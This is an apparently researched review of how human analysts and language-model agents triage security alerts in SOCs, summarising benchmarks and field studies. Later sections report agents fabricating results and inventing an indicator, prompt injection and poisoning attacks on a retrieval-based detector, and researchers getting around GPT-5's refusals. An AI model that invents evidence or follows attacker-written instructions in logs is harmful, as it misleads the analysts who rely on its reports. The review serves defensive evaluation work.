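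Successful attacks took far more effort to interpret than ordinary alerts. Of the 107 incident reports that recorded who worked on the case, 70 listed two or more analysts. The SOC detected about two-thirds of the attacks on the day they happened, but the investigations lasted 53 days on average.

Four of the 11 attacks in the overlapping period never reached an analyst through this tool because network alerts could not have revealed them. In another, an attacker broke into a badly configured database server at 3:42 one morning in November 2021 and began downloading files to it two minutes later. Yang and colleagues linked 1,101 alerts to the attack, but only one of them concerned the attacker's address. The rest recorded what the server did once the attacker controlled it, such as scanning other machines.

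The centre lets researchers connect from all over the world, so its mix of alerts may differ greatly from that of a bank behind a strict firewall. The data also leaves out alerts from software on individual machines, which might have caught some of the four attacks.

### Twelve analysts and six alarms

None of this shows how well analysts judge the alerts they do see. For *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) searched 257 documents for earlier tests of whether working analysts could explain their verdicts. They found one relevant peer-reviewed study, which had four participants.

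They then ran their own test in April 2025 with 12 full-time employees of a SOC in the German-speaking part of Europe. The six cases were real alarms the SOC's systems had raised weeks earlier. Participants worked alone for 30 minutes, with their usual tools and access but without AI. For each case, they decided whether the alarm was true or false and wrote down why. The researchers took the correct answers from the SOC's incident records and its asset database, which lists what each machine is for. Three reviewers then judged the written reasons.

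| Alarm | Correct answer | Right verdicts, out of 12 | Right verdict with a right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own scanner looking for weaknesses | False | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' traffic that a firewall rule allowed | False | 11 | 1 |
| A machine contacting an attacker's control server | True | 9 | 5 |
| Windows checking for an internet connection | False | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated transmissions on an unstable Wi-Fi link | False | 9 | 3 |
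| A malicious script in PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool | True | 10 | 4 |

Participants reached the right verdict in 60 of 72 decisions (83%). Moosmann and colleagues report that participants gave a correct reason in only 22 of those 60, although their results for the individual cases add up to 23. Of the other 12 decisions, nine were wrong and three were left blank.

The 83% should be compared with the 67% that a person would have scored by answering "false" every time, since four of the six alarms were false. In a SOC where 99% of alerts are harmless, someone who did the same would score 99% and miss every attack. The results on the two real attacks are therefore more informative. Participants recognised them in 19 of 24 decisions, dismissed them in four and left one blank. Security software had already blocked the connection in one case and quarantined the script in the other, so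 a wrong dismissal would have done less immediate harm than usual. One participant apparently took this as a reason to stop, writing that the action had been prevented and so was fine, although blocking a connection to a control server does not remove whatever on the machine tried to make it.

The correct answer to the Windows case is uncertain. The paper lists the alarm as false, but a footnote calls it true because the machine should never have produced that traffic. If the alarm was true, nine verdicts that the researchers marked correct were wrong, and three that they marked wrong were correct. The total number of correct verdicts would then fall to 54 of 72, or 75%.

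### What so small a sample can show

Treating the 72 decisions as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 73% to 90% for the success rate, and about 60% to 91% for the 24 decisions on real attacks. The real uncertainty is greater because the same 12 people judged the same six alarms. Adding participants would not resolve this uncertainty, because two attacks cannot represent all the attacks a SOC faces.

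The study is also too small to rank the alarms by difficulty. All 12 participants got the scanner alarm right and nine got the control server alarm right, but a gap at least that large would appear about 8% of the time even if the two were equally hard. Moosmann and colleagues do not claim that their results apply to other SOCs.

The sample shows that analysts in at least one working SOC often reached the right verdict without being able to give the right reason. The same people judged the same alarms, so the wide gap between 60 and 22 could not have arisen because one group was more skilled or had easier cases.

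The study conditions may have exaggerated this result. Participants had about five minutes per case, which most said was too short. They could not talk to each other, although 92% said they normally consult colleagues when unsure. None had more than three years' experience as a SOC analyst, and four had less than six months. In the earlier four-participant study, analysts took a median of 10 minutes per alert and got 36 of 40 verdicts right.

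Nearly all the information participants asked for was in the logs or the asset database, though many blamed a lack of data. The three best performers compared several log fields with the database and looked for related activity, while weaker performers tended to rely on a single field or on past experience. Analysts can therefore reach a verdict without using the organisational context they have on record. Neither confidence nor years in IT predicted who would explain an alarm well.

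### A right verdict for the wrong reason

The developers' traffic shows why reasons matter. Eleven participants correctly called the alarm false, and some said that it felt normal. The actual reason was that a company firewall rule allowed this traffic for developers. One participant's explanation was "download Ubuntu" (Ubuntu is a widely used operating system). That was true in a sense, but this SOC treats such downloads as suspicious because they can hide malicious activity. If an engineer had used that explanation to write an exception for Ubuntu downloads, the SOC would have started ignoring activity it wants to investigate.

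A ticket marked only "false positive" would hide this mistake, because the verdict was correct. The risk is greater if the SOC also retrains a detector on its analysts' verdicts, because the label does not show whether the analyst understood the case.

An analyst who is responsible for a verdict should be able to explain it when asked, and one who relied on instinct cannot fully do that, even if the verdict was right. A reviewer cannot check the reasoning, a colleague on the next shift cannot apply it to a similar alert, and a customer cannot tell whether the SOC was skilful or lucky. If the verdict later proves wrong, nobody can find the mistake in the reasoning.

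There is a case for being more lenient. Experienced people in many jobs recognise patterns they cannot put into words, and an employer might reasonably prefer an analyst who is usually right to one who writes well. Moosmann and colleagues accept that some participants may have known the reason but expressed it badly. The reasons were also hard to judge. The only explanation of the developers' traffic that counted as correct was "developer test", and one of the three reviewers initially rejected it as too vague.

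When most alerts are harmless, an analyst's instinct is hard to distinguish from a good guess. An analyst who says an alert feels normal may have noticed a subtle sign of legitimate activity, or may just be repeating the most common answer. No one can tell which from the verdict alone until a real attack also feels normal to the analyst.

### Giving junior analysts a procedure

If analysts overlook evidence that is already available, a fixed procedure might help. Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023), in *‘Give Me Structure’*, developed one with three senior specialists and tested it on ten junior analysts at a commercial SOC in the Netherlands. It has four stages:

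1. Check whether the alert is relevant, including how specific its signature is and whether the machine is one that the SOC monitors.
2. Look for other alerts, both earlier ones of the same type and those raised around the same time.
3. Gather context on the affected machine, such as its purpose and whether its behaviour changed.
4. Look for evidence of an attack and of whether it succeeded.

The procedure lists what analysts should look for but leaves the verdict to them. Five analysts used it and five worked as usual. Each decided whether to escalate each of 80 alerts. The full set contained 178 alerts from a real network and 22 that the researchers produced by replaying recorded malware traffic. One tier 2 analyst supplied the correct answers for 50 of the alerts, including all 22 from the replayed traffic.

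On those 50 alerts, analysts with the procedure were right 92% of the time and those without it 82%. The whole difference came from alerts that deserved escalation, where analysts were right in 39 of 44 decisions (89%) with the procedure and 29 of 44 (66%) without it. On alerts that did not deserve escalation, both groups were right in 53 of 56 decisions. An SOC whose queue is almost entirely harmless alerts would hardly notice the improvement if it tracked only overall accuracy.

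The procedure also seems to have made analysts' performance more consistent. Individual success rates on the alerts worth escalating ranged from 38% to 89% among analysts without it and from 82% to 100% among those with it. Without the procedure, whether the SOC caught an attack could depend heavily on which analyst was on shift.

The analysts' notes show how some of the errors happened. One analyst dismissed a connection to a malware control server because it contained only 10 packets, below a threshold of 50. The SOC had no such threshold for that type of alert. It came from the detection of repeated password guessing. In another case, two analysts dismissed an alert for a possible banking Trojan, partly because alerts of that type had usually been false. An analyst using the procedure also expected a false alert, remarking that such alerts were "never interesting for us", but escalated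 this one after looking at the other evidence.

Although experience of what is routine was a useful source of context in Alahmadi and colleagues' interviews, it misled people in this case. Past false alarms are evidence that the next alert is false, but they should count for less when another alert points to the same suspicious address.

The experiment has weaknesses. Kersten and colleagues had the first five recruits use the procedure and the next five work without it, rather than assigning them at random. Those who used it also received extra training, which could account for part of the gain. All the attacks involved malware. They did not measure whether the procedure slowed analysts down, which matters to a team with thousands of alerts waiting.

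Kersten, Beelen and colleagues later recorded five junior analysts thinking aloud through 400 unguided investigations (*A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert...*). The analysts often relied on assumptions about an alert without considering all the relevant evidence, and their methods varied by analyst and alert type. A second group of four, using a tool based on the four stages, gathered all the relevant information about real attacks in significantly fewer actions. The study used the same mix of 178 sampled alerts and 22 from replayed attacks as the earlier study, so it helps explain that study's result more than it independently confirms it.

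### An alert that nobody acted on

The best-known case of people setting aside a true alert is the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that Target had installed a $1.6 million malware detector some months earlier. The detector flagged the attackers' software, and Target's SOC in Bangalore escalated the alarm to the SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action.

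In this account, the detector worked and the first people to see the alert passed it on, so the failure came after the handover. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the new tool, while Kokulu and colleagues say that the reasons are unknown. Both groups mention the breach as background to their own research and did not investigate it, so the suggestion of scepticism is best treated as a guess.

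Who was at fault depends on why the alarm did not lead to a prompt response. Somebody in Minneapolis may have examined it and wrongly judged it benign. They may have thought it was real but chosen a poor response by treating it as not urgent. Or the alarm may have sat in a queue without anyone assessing it, in which case the fault would lie more with whoever ran the queue.

The detector could also have deleted the malicious file automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, this was not unusual, because most SOCs that receive many false alarms do not trust a tool to take actions that could disrupt the business. The response therefore depended on a person in Minneapolis acting on the alarm.

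## How well do language-model agents investigate alerts alone?

At Target, people received the alarm, but the response stalled. A language-model agent can start investigating an alert within seconds, at any hour, and some agents already close alerts without an analyst. Whether a SOC should allow this depends largely on how many alerts about real attacks the agents close by mistake.

### One query at a time

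A language model only produces text. To investigate anything, it needs a surrounding program that passes its requests to other software and returns the results. The model and this program together make up the agent. For an alert on the accountant's two logins, an investigation might go like this:

1. The program gives the model the alert, a list of tools and instructions on what to decide.
2. The model writes a query, such as a request for the accountant's sign-ins over the past month.
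3. The program runs the query and adds the result to the text the model has to read.
4. The model reads everything so far and writes another query. If the sign-ins include an unfamiliar phone, it may ask which devices the company has registered to the accountant.
5. When the model has enough evidence, or reaches a limit on the number of steps, it writes a verdict and its reasons.

Unlike a detector, which reads the same fields for every event, an agent chooses what to read next based on what it has already found. It can therefore look for facts that distinguish cases with identical alerts. For example, an agent with access to the company's travel bookings could clear an alert about a travelling employee's login, even if no engineer had connected the bookings to the detector.

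An agent can fetch only what is recorded in a system it can query, so, like a detector, it cannot find out about permission that a manager gave only in speech. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave agents security logs and a list of machines to search. They note that some events stay ambiguous without further records, such as account roles and approved maintenance, which an organisation could supply through extra tools. For three of the 225 attack alerts in their test, the log line matched one from benign activity except for the time and a process number, and the best system they tested missed all three.

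Agents are also less predictable than detectors. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) ran two models three times each with settings meant to make the output repeatable. The models still chose different commands for similar questions, and a single wrong command could change the final answer.

Agents are also slow and expensive by comparison. The most expensive system that Tsegai and colleagues tested took about 13 seconds and 11 cents per alert. At that price, reading the million daily log records of Axelsson's small site would cost about $109,000 a day, so an agent needs a detector to filter the records first.

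### Finding facts about a known attack

In some tests, the agent starts from a confirmed attack and has to work out the details. Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) built one such test, *ExCyTIn-Bench*, by staging eight multi-step attacks on a fictional company in Microsoft's cloud. They gave agents a database of 57 log tables. Each of the 589 test questions starts from one alert and asks for a specific fact elsewhere in the logs, such as an account's identifier. A correct answer earns one point. A wrong answer earns 0.4 if it contains the finding one step before the correct one, and less if it contains only earlier findings.

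Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average score, 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 with 0.582. GPT-4o, an older model, scored 0.293. Because the scoring gives partial credit, 0.606 does not mean the agent answered 61% of questions correctly. Nine of the 12 authors work for Microsoft, whose products generated the logs, so the test is not fully independent of vendors.

The agents relied heavily on alerts that detectors had already raised. In a separate comparison by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 0.260 when it could search both raw logs and alerts, 0.213 with only the logs, and 0.459 with only the alerts. The questions came from the alert records, which explains part of the gain with alerts alone, but the drop without alerts suggests that agents would do worse on attacks that set off few detectors.

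Jajodia and colleagues tested 11 models on 229 questions about 25 incidents from training platforms for security analysts. The best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, correctly answered an average of 82% of the questions per incident, but got every question right in only eight incidents. Small error rates add up over a long investigation. If errors were independent, an agent with that accuracy and about nine questions per incident would complete only about four of the 25 without a mistake.

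Solutions to such exercises are often public, so a model may have seen them in training. The researchers therefore also used exercises published after the models' training data ended. GPT-5 answered 17 of 20 questions on these correctly, so memory alone is unlikely to explain its results. In the main test, GPT-5 stopped with policy-violation errors until the researchers worked around its safeguards. This is a practical problem for a SOC that handles malware every day.

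*CyberSOCEval* (2025) covers less of the job. Its multiple-choice questions concern malware reports and threat intelligence that someone has already collected, so it does not test whether an agent can find evidence. It is a demanding test of reading evidence, because one of its two scores gives credit only for choosing all the correct options and no others, according to *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025).

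### Deciding whether an alert is an attack

In triage, the agent does not know whether there was an attack. Jajodia and colleagues tested triage on 135 alerts, of which 55 were true, and describe the results as strong. However, each alert came with a file of network traffic, so the agent did not have to work out where to look.

Tsegai and colleagues tested agents without that help. They replayed four days of logs, which included a multi-stage attack, through a SIEM platform and gave the agents 1,247 of the resulting alerts, one at a time. The agents had to search the logs and then close or escalate each alert. The researchers knew which events belonged to the attack but did not tell the agents.

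The study compared five common ways of organising an agent, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The simplest agent made up to three tool calls and answered once. Of the other four, one searched for longer, one took a majority vote of three investigations, one reviewed its own verdict, and one wrote and answered checking questions before settling on a verdict.

All five agents missed at least 40% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70%. The simplest agent did best and cost the least. It missed 91 of the 225 attack alerts, and its reported scores imply that it escalated only one benign alert. Its overall accuracy was therefore about 93%, which does not reflect how many attacks it missed.

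Between them, the five agents caught 199 of those attacks, so most were detectable with the tools provided. The agents differed in what they searched for and how they interpreted the results.

### When a search finds nothing

Many of the misses followed empty searches. An agent that searched and decided step by step closed 99% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30% when at least one did. Four of the five agents closed at least 88% of attack alerts when their searches returned nothing. Harder cases may produce more empty searches, so the empty results may not have caused all of these errors.

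An empty search result shows only that nothing matched that query. In a later test, an agent investigated an alert from a scan in which the attacker requested many web addresses in turn. The agent searched the logs for the one address named in the alert, found only the original alert, and closed the case, although the same logs recorded the scan's requests to other addresses.

Asking the same model to reconsider its verdicts made them less accurate overall. The agent that reviewed its own verdicts changed 95 of them, correcting 16 and making 79 wrong. The agent that wrote checking questions corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. In most of the self-review changes, the model had retrieved no new records and had only reinterpreted those it already had.

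Jajodia and colleagues also found that some models fabricated answers or simulated results without supporting evidence. This was among the three most common causes of failure for three of the 11 models, two of which were versions of Meta's older Llama 3.1. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed mainly because of wrong commands and earlier mistakes that undermined later answers.

Newer models fail less often, but their failures can be harder to notice. GPT-4o gave up on 26% of the questions and answered 19% wrongly, while GPT-5 gave up on fewer than 1% and answered 15% wrongly. When an agent gives up, SOC staff know that someone else must look at the case, but when it answers wrongly, they may mistake the answer for a right one.

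### Trusting another tool's assurance

An agent also reads the conclusions of other security tools, which may be wrong. Liu and Gao (2026) studied this problem in *Trusting the Tool*, but their models were checking code for security weaknesses, so the results may not carry over fully to alert investigation. They tested 11 model configurations using 916 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, and gave the models notes from a code-analysis program, some true and some fabricated.

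False assurances, which were notes describing a safety check that the code lacked, lowered the models' detection of real weaknesses by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms, which were notes describing an existing check as missing, never significantly lowered accuracy. The models tended to search for the check and find it.

Telling models to treat the notes sceptically did not reliably help, and the most promising wording failed in a repeat test on new code. Checking each note in a separate step, then showing the model which ones had failed the check, raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the notes contained false assurances. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and not statistically significant.

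If SOC agents behave the same way, a tool that wrongly reports "clean" is more dangerous to them than one that wrongly reports "malicious". People can make a similar mistake. An analyst in Moosmann and colleagues' study stopped investigating because the connection had been blocked.

### Making the agent justify closing an alert

Tsegai and colleagues designed their own system, AIDA, to counter the errors they had found. One model investigates and commits to a verdict. A second model receives the evidence but not the first model's reasoning, and checks for contradictions and gaps. A third model makes the decision. The system can close an alert only if it has found positive evidence that the activity was benign or has searched thoroughly enough to justify closure.

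One of its cases began with seven successful logins to a mail account within three minutes. The first model classified this as an attack, with a stated confidence of 0.95, because the logins were too close together for a person to have made them. The second model generated the counterargument that there had been no failed logins or connections from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The third model correctly closed the alert.

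Using the same GPT-4.1 model as the other agents, AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and escalated 12 benign ones. AIDA's designers ran this test themselves and had adjusted its instructions using 170 other alerts from the same attack, so an independent test might be less favourable. On 337 alerts from a second attack in the same collection of datasets, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms.

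The drop in missed attacks seems to come from the first model's instructions and the way the system organises evidence, including its treatment of a search with no results as leaving the question open. The debate between models does not explain the drop. On a sample of 300 alerts, the first model alone caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, as many as the full system, which processed more than five times as much text. The other two models cut false alarms from five to one. On the full set of alerts, all 31 verdicts that the third model overturned were decisions by the first model to escalate benign alerts.

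Results still varied by model on the same 300 alerts with the same procedure. The small open model Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1's results. Gemma4 31B caught every attack, but more than a third of its escalations were false alarms. Llama 3.1 8B caught fewer than one attack in ten.

AIDA's score is a weak test of investigation because a very simple rule could have sorted most of the alerts. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two kinds of scanning aimed at websites. Two alert types, both for failed web requests, also covered 220 of the attack alerts, though not exactly the same ones, and included no benign alerts. A script that escalated those two types and closed everything else would have scored higher than AIDA, with five misses and no false alarms. Nobody could have relied on that script in advance, since broken links and faulty software also cause failed requests. Only two alerts came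 from the attacker gaining higher privileges on a machine, and AIDA missed one of them.

### Agreement with analysts

Tsegai and colleagues could count missed attacks because they had a list of the attack events, which a working SOC doesn't have. When a vendor tests its agent on a customer's alerts, it can usually compare the agent's verdicts only with those of the customer's analysts. The share that match measures agreement, which equals accuracy only if the analysts are always right.

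Suppose that a SOC receives 10,000 alerts, of which 100 come from real attacks. Its analysts escalate 200 alerts, made up of 80 attack alerts and 120 benign ones, and close the rest. Three imaginary agents then work through the same alerts:

| Agent | Agreement with analysts | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Closes every alert | 98% | 100 |
| Is always right | 98.6% | 0 |
| Copies the analysts | 100% | 20 |

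When agents are scored on how often they agree with analysts who closed 98% of the alerts, an agent that closes every alert scores 98%. An agent that is always right scores only slightly higher because it loses a point each time it corrects an analyst, so the highest score goes to an agent that repeats all the analysts' mistakes.

Academic tests can have the same problem. Microsoft's GUIDE, one of the public collections that Ndichu and colleagues list, contains 1.6 million alerts from real organisations, labelled through analysts' triage, so a high score on it shows that a system reproduces those labels. With staged attacks, the correct labels are more certain but the alerts are less realistic. A SOC can combine staged attacks with real alerts by planting alerts from known attacks in its ordinary queue, as Kersten and colleagues did with analysts, and reporting the share that the agent misses.

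### Text that an attacker wrote

Attackers write some of the text that an agent reads in logs and emails, and they can use it to try to influence the agent's verdict. They cannot do this to a detector that reads only numbers, such as packet lengths, though they can try to evade it in other ways.

Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, tested a small language model that classifies network connections by comparing them with stored examples. When the model read one example, misleading instructions in it changed the classification in 35–55% of cases, compared with 0.6–2.4% when it read several.

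The researchers also falsified entries in the collection of examples and added defences that gave suspicious entries less weight. The defended system performed as well as the undefended one had on clean data when 1% of the entries were falsified, but reached only 57% of that level when 30% were.

The undefended system's clean performance was already poor. On a common set of 499 connections, its average F1 score across the traffic categories was 0.27, while XGBoost, a conventional classifier, reached 0.68. The system also doesn't choose its own queries, so the percentages don't apply directly to an agent that investigates alerts. Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge that AIDA may decide wrongly when an attacker has influenced the evidence, but they did not measure how often.

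### Does the evidence support full autonomy?

In a May 2026 survey, Ndichu and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not yet support fully autonomous AI decisions in security-critical SOC work. They collected studies up to early April and examined 87 in depth. They said analysts contribute contextual judgement, recognition of threats unlike an AI system's training data, and ethical accountability, among other things. Better models might match people on the first two, but performing well on tests cannot make a model accountable.

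Their conclusion also reflects a shortage of suitable tests. None of the language-model benchmarks they compared directly measured triage accuracy on real alerts or how well analysts' tools resist misleading instructions. They found no public dataset that combined analysts' verdicts with organisational context and at least six months of alerts.

Models have improved quickly. The best score on Wu and colleagues' test is about twice GPT-4o's, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed 18% of the questions in Jajodia and colleagues' test, compared with 45% for GPT-4o. The strongest commercial models in all these tests date from 2025, so current ones would probably do better. GPT-4.1's miss rates of 40–70% are therefore a poor guide to how an agent built on a current model would perform.

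The survey's conclusion may therefore understate what agents can now do, but these newer results do not overturn it. A better score on a staged attack does not show how an agent would perform on a particular company's alerts, where the company has undocumented exceptions and the attacker knows that an agent is reading the alerts. Tsegai and colleagues present AIDA as support for analysts and recommend that humans review high-impact decisions.

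Their test also left out cases like the accountant's. All 433 alerts for successful mail logins in the main sample were benign, so an agent could have closed them all unread without losing points. An organisation that wants an agent to close login alerts by itself would need a test that includes some logins with stolen passwords.

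## How do analysts and agents share the judgement in practice?

When a SOC uses an agent to support its analysts, a person reads the agent's report and decides what to file. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studied these decisions in a large university's SOC. Over about 14 months of fieldwork, two doctoral students worked shifts there as tier 1 analysts, built an agent for that job, and recorded what their colleagues did with its reports.

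### An agent that could only look things up

The students found that analysts spent much of a shift copying values from one system into another and waiting for results, and a small fraction of it deciding whether an alert was a real intrusion. The students therefore designed their agent, the Companion, to do the copying.

Given a ticket number, the agent looked up the outside address in services that track malicious addresses. It then searched the SIEM for the device inside the university that had contacted that address, and used two internal tools to find the device's name and owner. It wrote up the results in the SOC's usual format, with a verdict and a recommendation.

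The agent's tools were all read-only, so it could not close a ticket, disable an account or block an address. A run that went wrong wasted an investigation but changed nothing on the network. The agent used small models, mainly GLM-4.7-Flash, hosted inside the SOC, so internal addresses and people's names stayed on the university's own systems.

Other analysts could use the agent during the last four months of the fieldwork. Banstola and colleagues examined the 108 tickets that six of these analysts ran through it between 29 April and 31 July 2026. Three of the six handled 100 of the tickets. The researchers offered the agent only to analysts whom the SOC's managers judged more experienced, to reduce the risk that its errors would go unnoticed. Analysts also chose which tickets to give it, and may have avoided the unusual ones. The results therefore describe selected tickets and analysts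 at one university.

### Keeping the evidence but changing the verdict

For each ticket, the researchers compared the agent's draft with the report the analyst filed. Analysts kept some or all of the draft's text on 98 tickets (91%), its verdict on 72 (67%) and its recommendation on 74 (69%). On the 34 tickets where they didn't keep the recommendation, they replaced the agent's proposed action with no action.

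Analysts who rejected the agent's recommendation usually kept the rest of its investigation. Banstola and colleagues scored how closely the wording of each filed report matched the agent's draft. A pasted draft scored nearly 100%, while a report written from scratch scored about 50% because it named the same addresses and machines. The median score was 94% when analysts removed the recommendation and 97% when they kept it. On 20 tickets, the analyst pasted essentially the whole draft and changed only the recommendation.

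The gap between 91% and 67% shows that analysts often accepted the agent's evidence but not its conclusion. The size of the gap depends partly on the measures, because a draft counted as used if any of its prose survived, whereas a verdict counted as kept only if its category stayed the same. Analysts used the text word for word on just 35 tickets.

The overall percentages also combine verdicts that analysts treated very differently. The counts that Banstola and colleagues report imply this breakdown:

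| Agent's verdict | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst left as uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts accepted every benign verdict the agent gave. On the other 70 tickets, they kept its verdict 34 times and its recommendation 36 times. When they changed a verdict, they almost always made it less serious.

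None of this shows who was right, because nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets. The analysts had also read the agent's report before deciding, so their agreement was not a separate opinion. This matters most for the 38 benign verdicts, because a ticket for an attack that both the agent and the analyst missed would look the same as one closed correctly. The simplest agent in Tsegai and colleagues' tests made nearly all of its errors by closing alerts about real attacks.

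### A tunnel on a student network

Most of the changed verdicts were on alerts the agent had labelled uncertain. Analysts closed 26 of those 40 as benign, and 15 of the 26 came from a single signature. This signature detects a type of web address that the internet company Cloudflare provides for tunnels, which let people outside a private network reach a machine inside it. Attackers use these tunnels to control machines they have broken into. One of the alerts includes a request for the SOC to confirm that the traffic is legitimate, given this potential for abuse.

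Students ran their own devices on this network, and it was normal for one of them to set up a tunnel. The analysts knew this, but the agent had no tool for finding it out. Its verdict of "uncertain" was reasonable given the evidence it had, and Banstola and colleagues attribute the uncertainty to a lack of prior knowledge rather than a failure of reasoning.

The analysts knew that tunnels were usually harmless, but they could not tell from this whether an attacker had set up a particular one. To find out, someone would have to ask the device's owner or examine what else the machine had done. The analysts also did not always want to leave the tunnels alone. On one ticket, an analyst told the agent to change its report to recommend blocking the tunnel service.

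An engineer could give the agent this local knowledge by adding to its instructions that tunnels are normal here. The agent would then probably label most tunnel alerts benign, and analysts would have less reason to look at them. The engineer would have decided those cases in advance, much as the author of the out-of-office script did for travel alerts. The instruction would need careful wording. During one investigation, an analyst told the agent that everything ending in the university's web domain was not malicious. As a permanent instruction, that would also cover a university server that an attacker had taken over.

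### Seven direct conflicts

On seven tickets, the agent's verdict was malicious but the analyst closed the case as benign. Banstola and colleagues consider only one of these a clear error by the agent. In that case, a Windows computer had contacted a public service that reports a visitor's internet address. The service is harmless, but a signature flags traffic to it because some password-stealing malware uses it to find out where a victim is. The alert linked to a page about one such piece of malware as background. The agent found no matching activity on the computer, yet its report named the malware as though it were there.

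The researchers regard the other six as judgement calls. Five depended on how much weight to give an address's clean reputation when the traffic matched a signature for malicious activity. In four of these, the traffic came from large cloud companies' addresses and matched signatures for the messages that attackers use to control infected machines. The agent labelled the traffic malicious, while the analysts closed the tickets as benign because the firewall had already dropped it.

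In those four cases, the analyst and the agent may have been answering different questions. A blocked attack needs a less urgent response, but it is still malicious. If the traffic came from an attacker, "malicious, no action needed" would have been a more accurate record than "benign", and a better label for any detector later trained on the tickets. A clean reputation is also weak evidence that a cloud company's address is harmless, since anyone can rent a server there and use it before a reputation service flags it. But signatures also match harmless traffic, so the agent's verdicts may have been wrong.

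### An indicator that no tool returned

In another investigation of a tunnel alert, the agent reported a suspicious web address that the model had made up. The address had the right form for a Cloudflare tunnel, but it did not appear in the alert or in any result from the agent's tools. Nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding, and the analyst discovered the problem only by asking where the address had come from.

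Some of the agent's other failures were easier to see. It called a tool incorrectly twice, and the tool returned an error each time. On 12 tickets, its searches failed to identify the device, user or contents of the traffic, and analysts filled in the missing details.

Banstola and colleagues take the discovery of the invented address as a sign that analysts stayed alert. They also searched the records of all 108 tickets and found no other invented evidence, which suggests that such inventions were uncommon. Still, analysts seldom questioned the agent directly. They sent it a further message on only 17 tickets, demanded raw evidence on six and asked it to explain its method or source on one. They could also check its work without messaging it, because the screen displayed every query and result.

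The SOC had not officially adopted the agent, and the researchers say analysts used it at their own risk, which probably encouraged caution. They leave open whether analysts would trust it differently if managers approved it.

### Screenshots of the sources

At first, analysts hardly used the agent, closing only three of the 108 tickets with it in more than four weeks. The agent presented its search results as text, and analysts were unwilling to accept correct results in this form. One insisted on repeating every query by hand, which removed any reason to use the agent.

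On 28 May, the researchers added a feature that opened the page behind each lookup and took a screenshot. Analysts could check the finding at a glance and attach the screenshot to the ticket. A language model can invent a finding, such as a reputation service having flagged an address, but this model handled only text and could not have produced the image.

Use then rose from close to zero to 47.9% of the SOC's tickets over the last four weeks measured, with a peak of 65.4% in one week. Analysts kept at least some of the agent's screenshots on 90% of the 105 tickets closed after the change. Banstola and colleagues conclude that adoption depended on both the accuracy of the agent's work and whether analysts could verify it quickly. Their reasoning is sound, since an agent saves little effort if checking its report takes as long as investigating the alert.

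The figures cannot isolate the effect of the screenshots. The researchers acknowledge that three earlier tickets are too few for a comparison, and they also introduced a new report layout in July. Weekly use also depended on who was working. Besides aiding verification, including screenshots in the drafts saved analysts the work of attaching them, as they always did in their own reports.

A screenshot can show that a source displayed a certain result, but not that the result is related to the alert. In the case of the password-stealing malware, the agent looked up the malware on a reputation service. It could have provided a genuine screenshot of that page even though the claim that the malware was on the computer was false.

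### Instructions that analysts wrote

Analysts could also rewrite the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that govern how it investigates and lays out its report. Drafts made with different prompts survived to very different degrees:

| Instructions | Tickets | Median match with the filed report |
|---|---|---|
| Original default | 38 | 69.8% |
| Researchers' revised default | 15 | 94.2% |
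| Written by an analyst | 55 | 98.2% |

Banstola and colleagues conclude that analysts become more comfortable trusting the agent as they shape its behaviour. However, the revised default changed only the report's layout, and its drafts survived almost as well as those from analysts' own prompts. Much of the difference may therefore be due to analysts not having to reformat the report. Analysts who wrote their own prompts may also have been the most enthusiastic users.

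The prompts affect responsibility because, besides layout, they can control the order in which the agent tries its tools and when it abandons a line of inquiry. Some analysts, for example, stop checking outside addresses once the traffic looks like a routine software update. If one of them writes that habit into a prompt, the agent will leave the same evidence out of every later report on such traffic, and the analyst will have helped decide those cases before seeing them.

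Two analysts with different prompts could also get different investigations of the same alert. Anyone reviewing a wrong verdict would need to know which prompt the agent had used. The university's system recorded the prompt, along with the agent's queries and their results.

### Time saved, with a weak baseline

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the agent saved its three main users 30–50% of the time they spent on a ticket. They could measure how long tickets took with the agent. No system recorded when an analyst began work on a ticket without it, so for comparison they asked the analysts beforehand how long tickets usually took by hand.

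| Analyst | Median time with the agent | Analyst's estimate by hand |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | 9.9 minutes | 10–20 minutes |
| A3 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, or up to an hour for a novel ticket |
| A5 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20–30 if complex |

The first two analysts seem to have worked faster with the agent. The result for A5 depends on which tickets A5 chose. If most were complex, the agent may have saved a little time, but if most were routine, they took more than twice as long as A5's estimate. A5 nevertheless said the agent saved 10 minutes per ticket.

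The time measurements have errors in both directions. The clock kept running when an analyst went to another alert or finished a shift, which makes the agent look slower than it was. Analysts may also have picked tickets the agent handled well, which would make it look faster. They gave their opinions of the agent to the colleagues who had built it, so they may have rated it too favourably. A2 clearly relied on it, saying near the end of the study, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

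### Other workplaces

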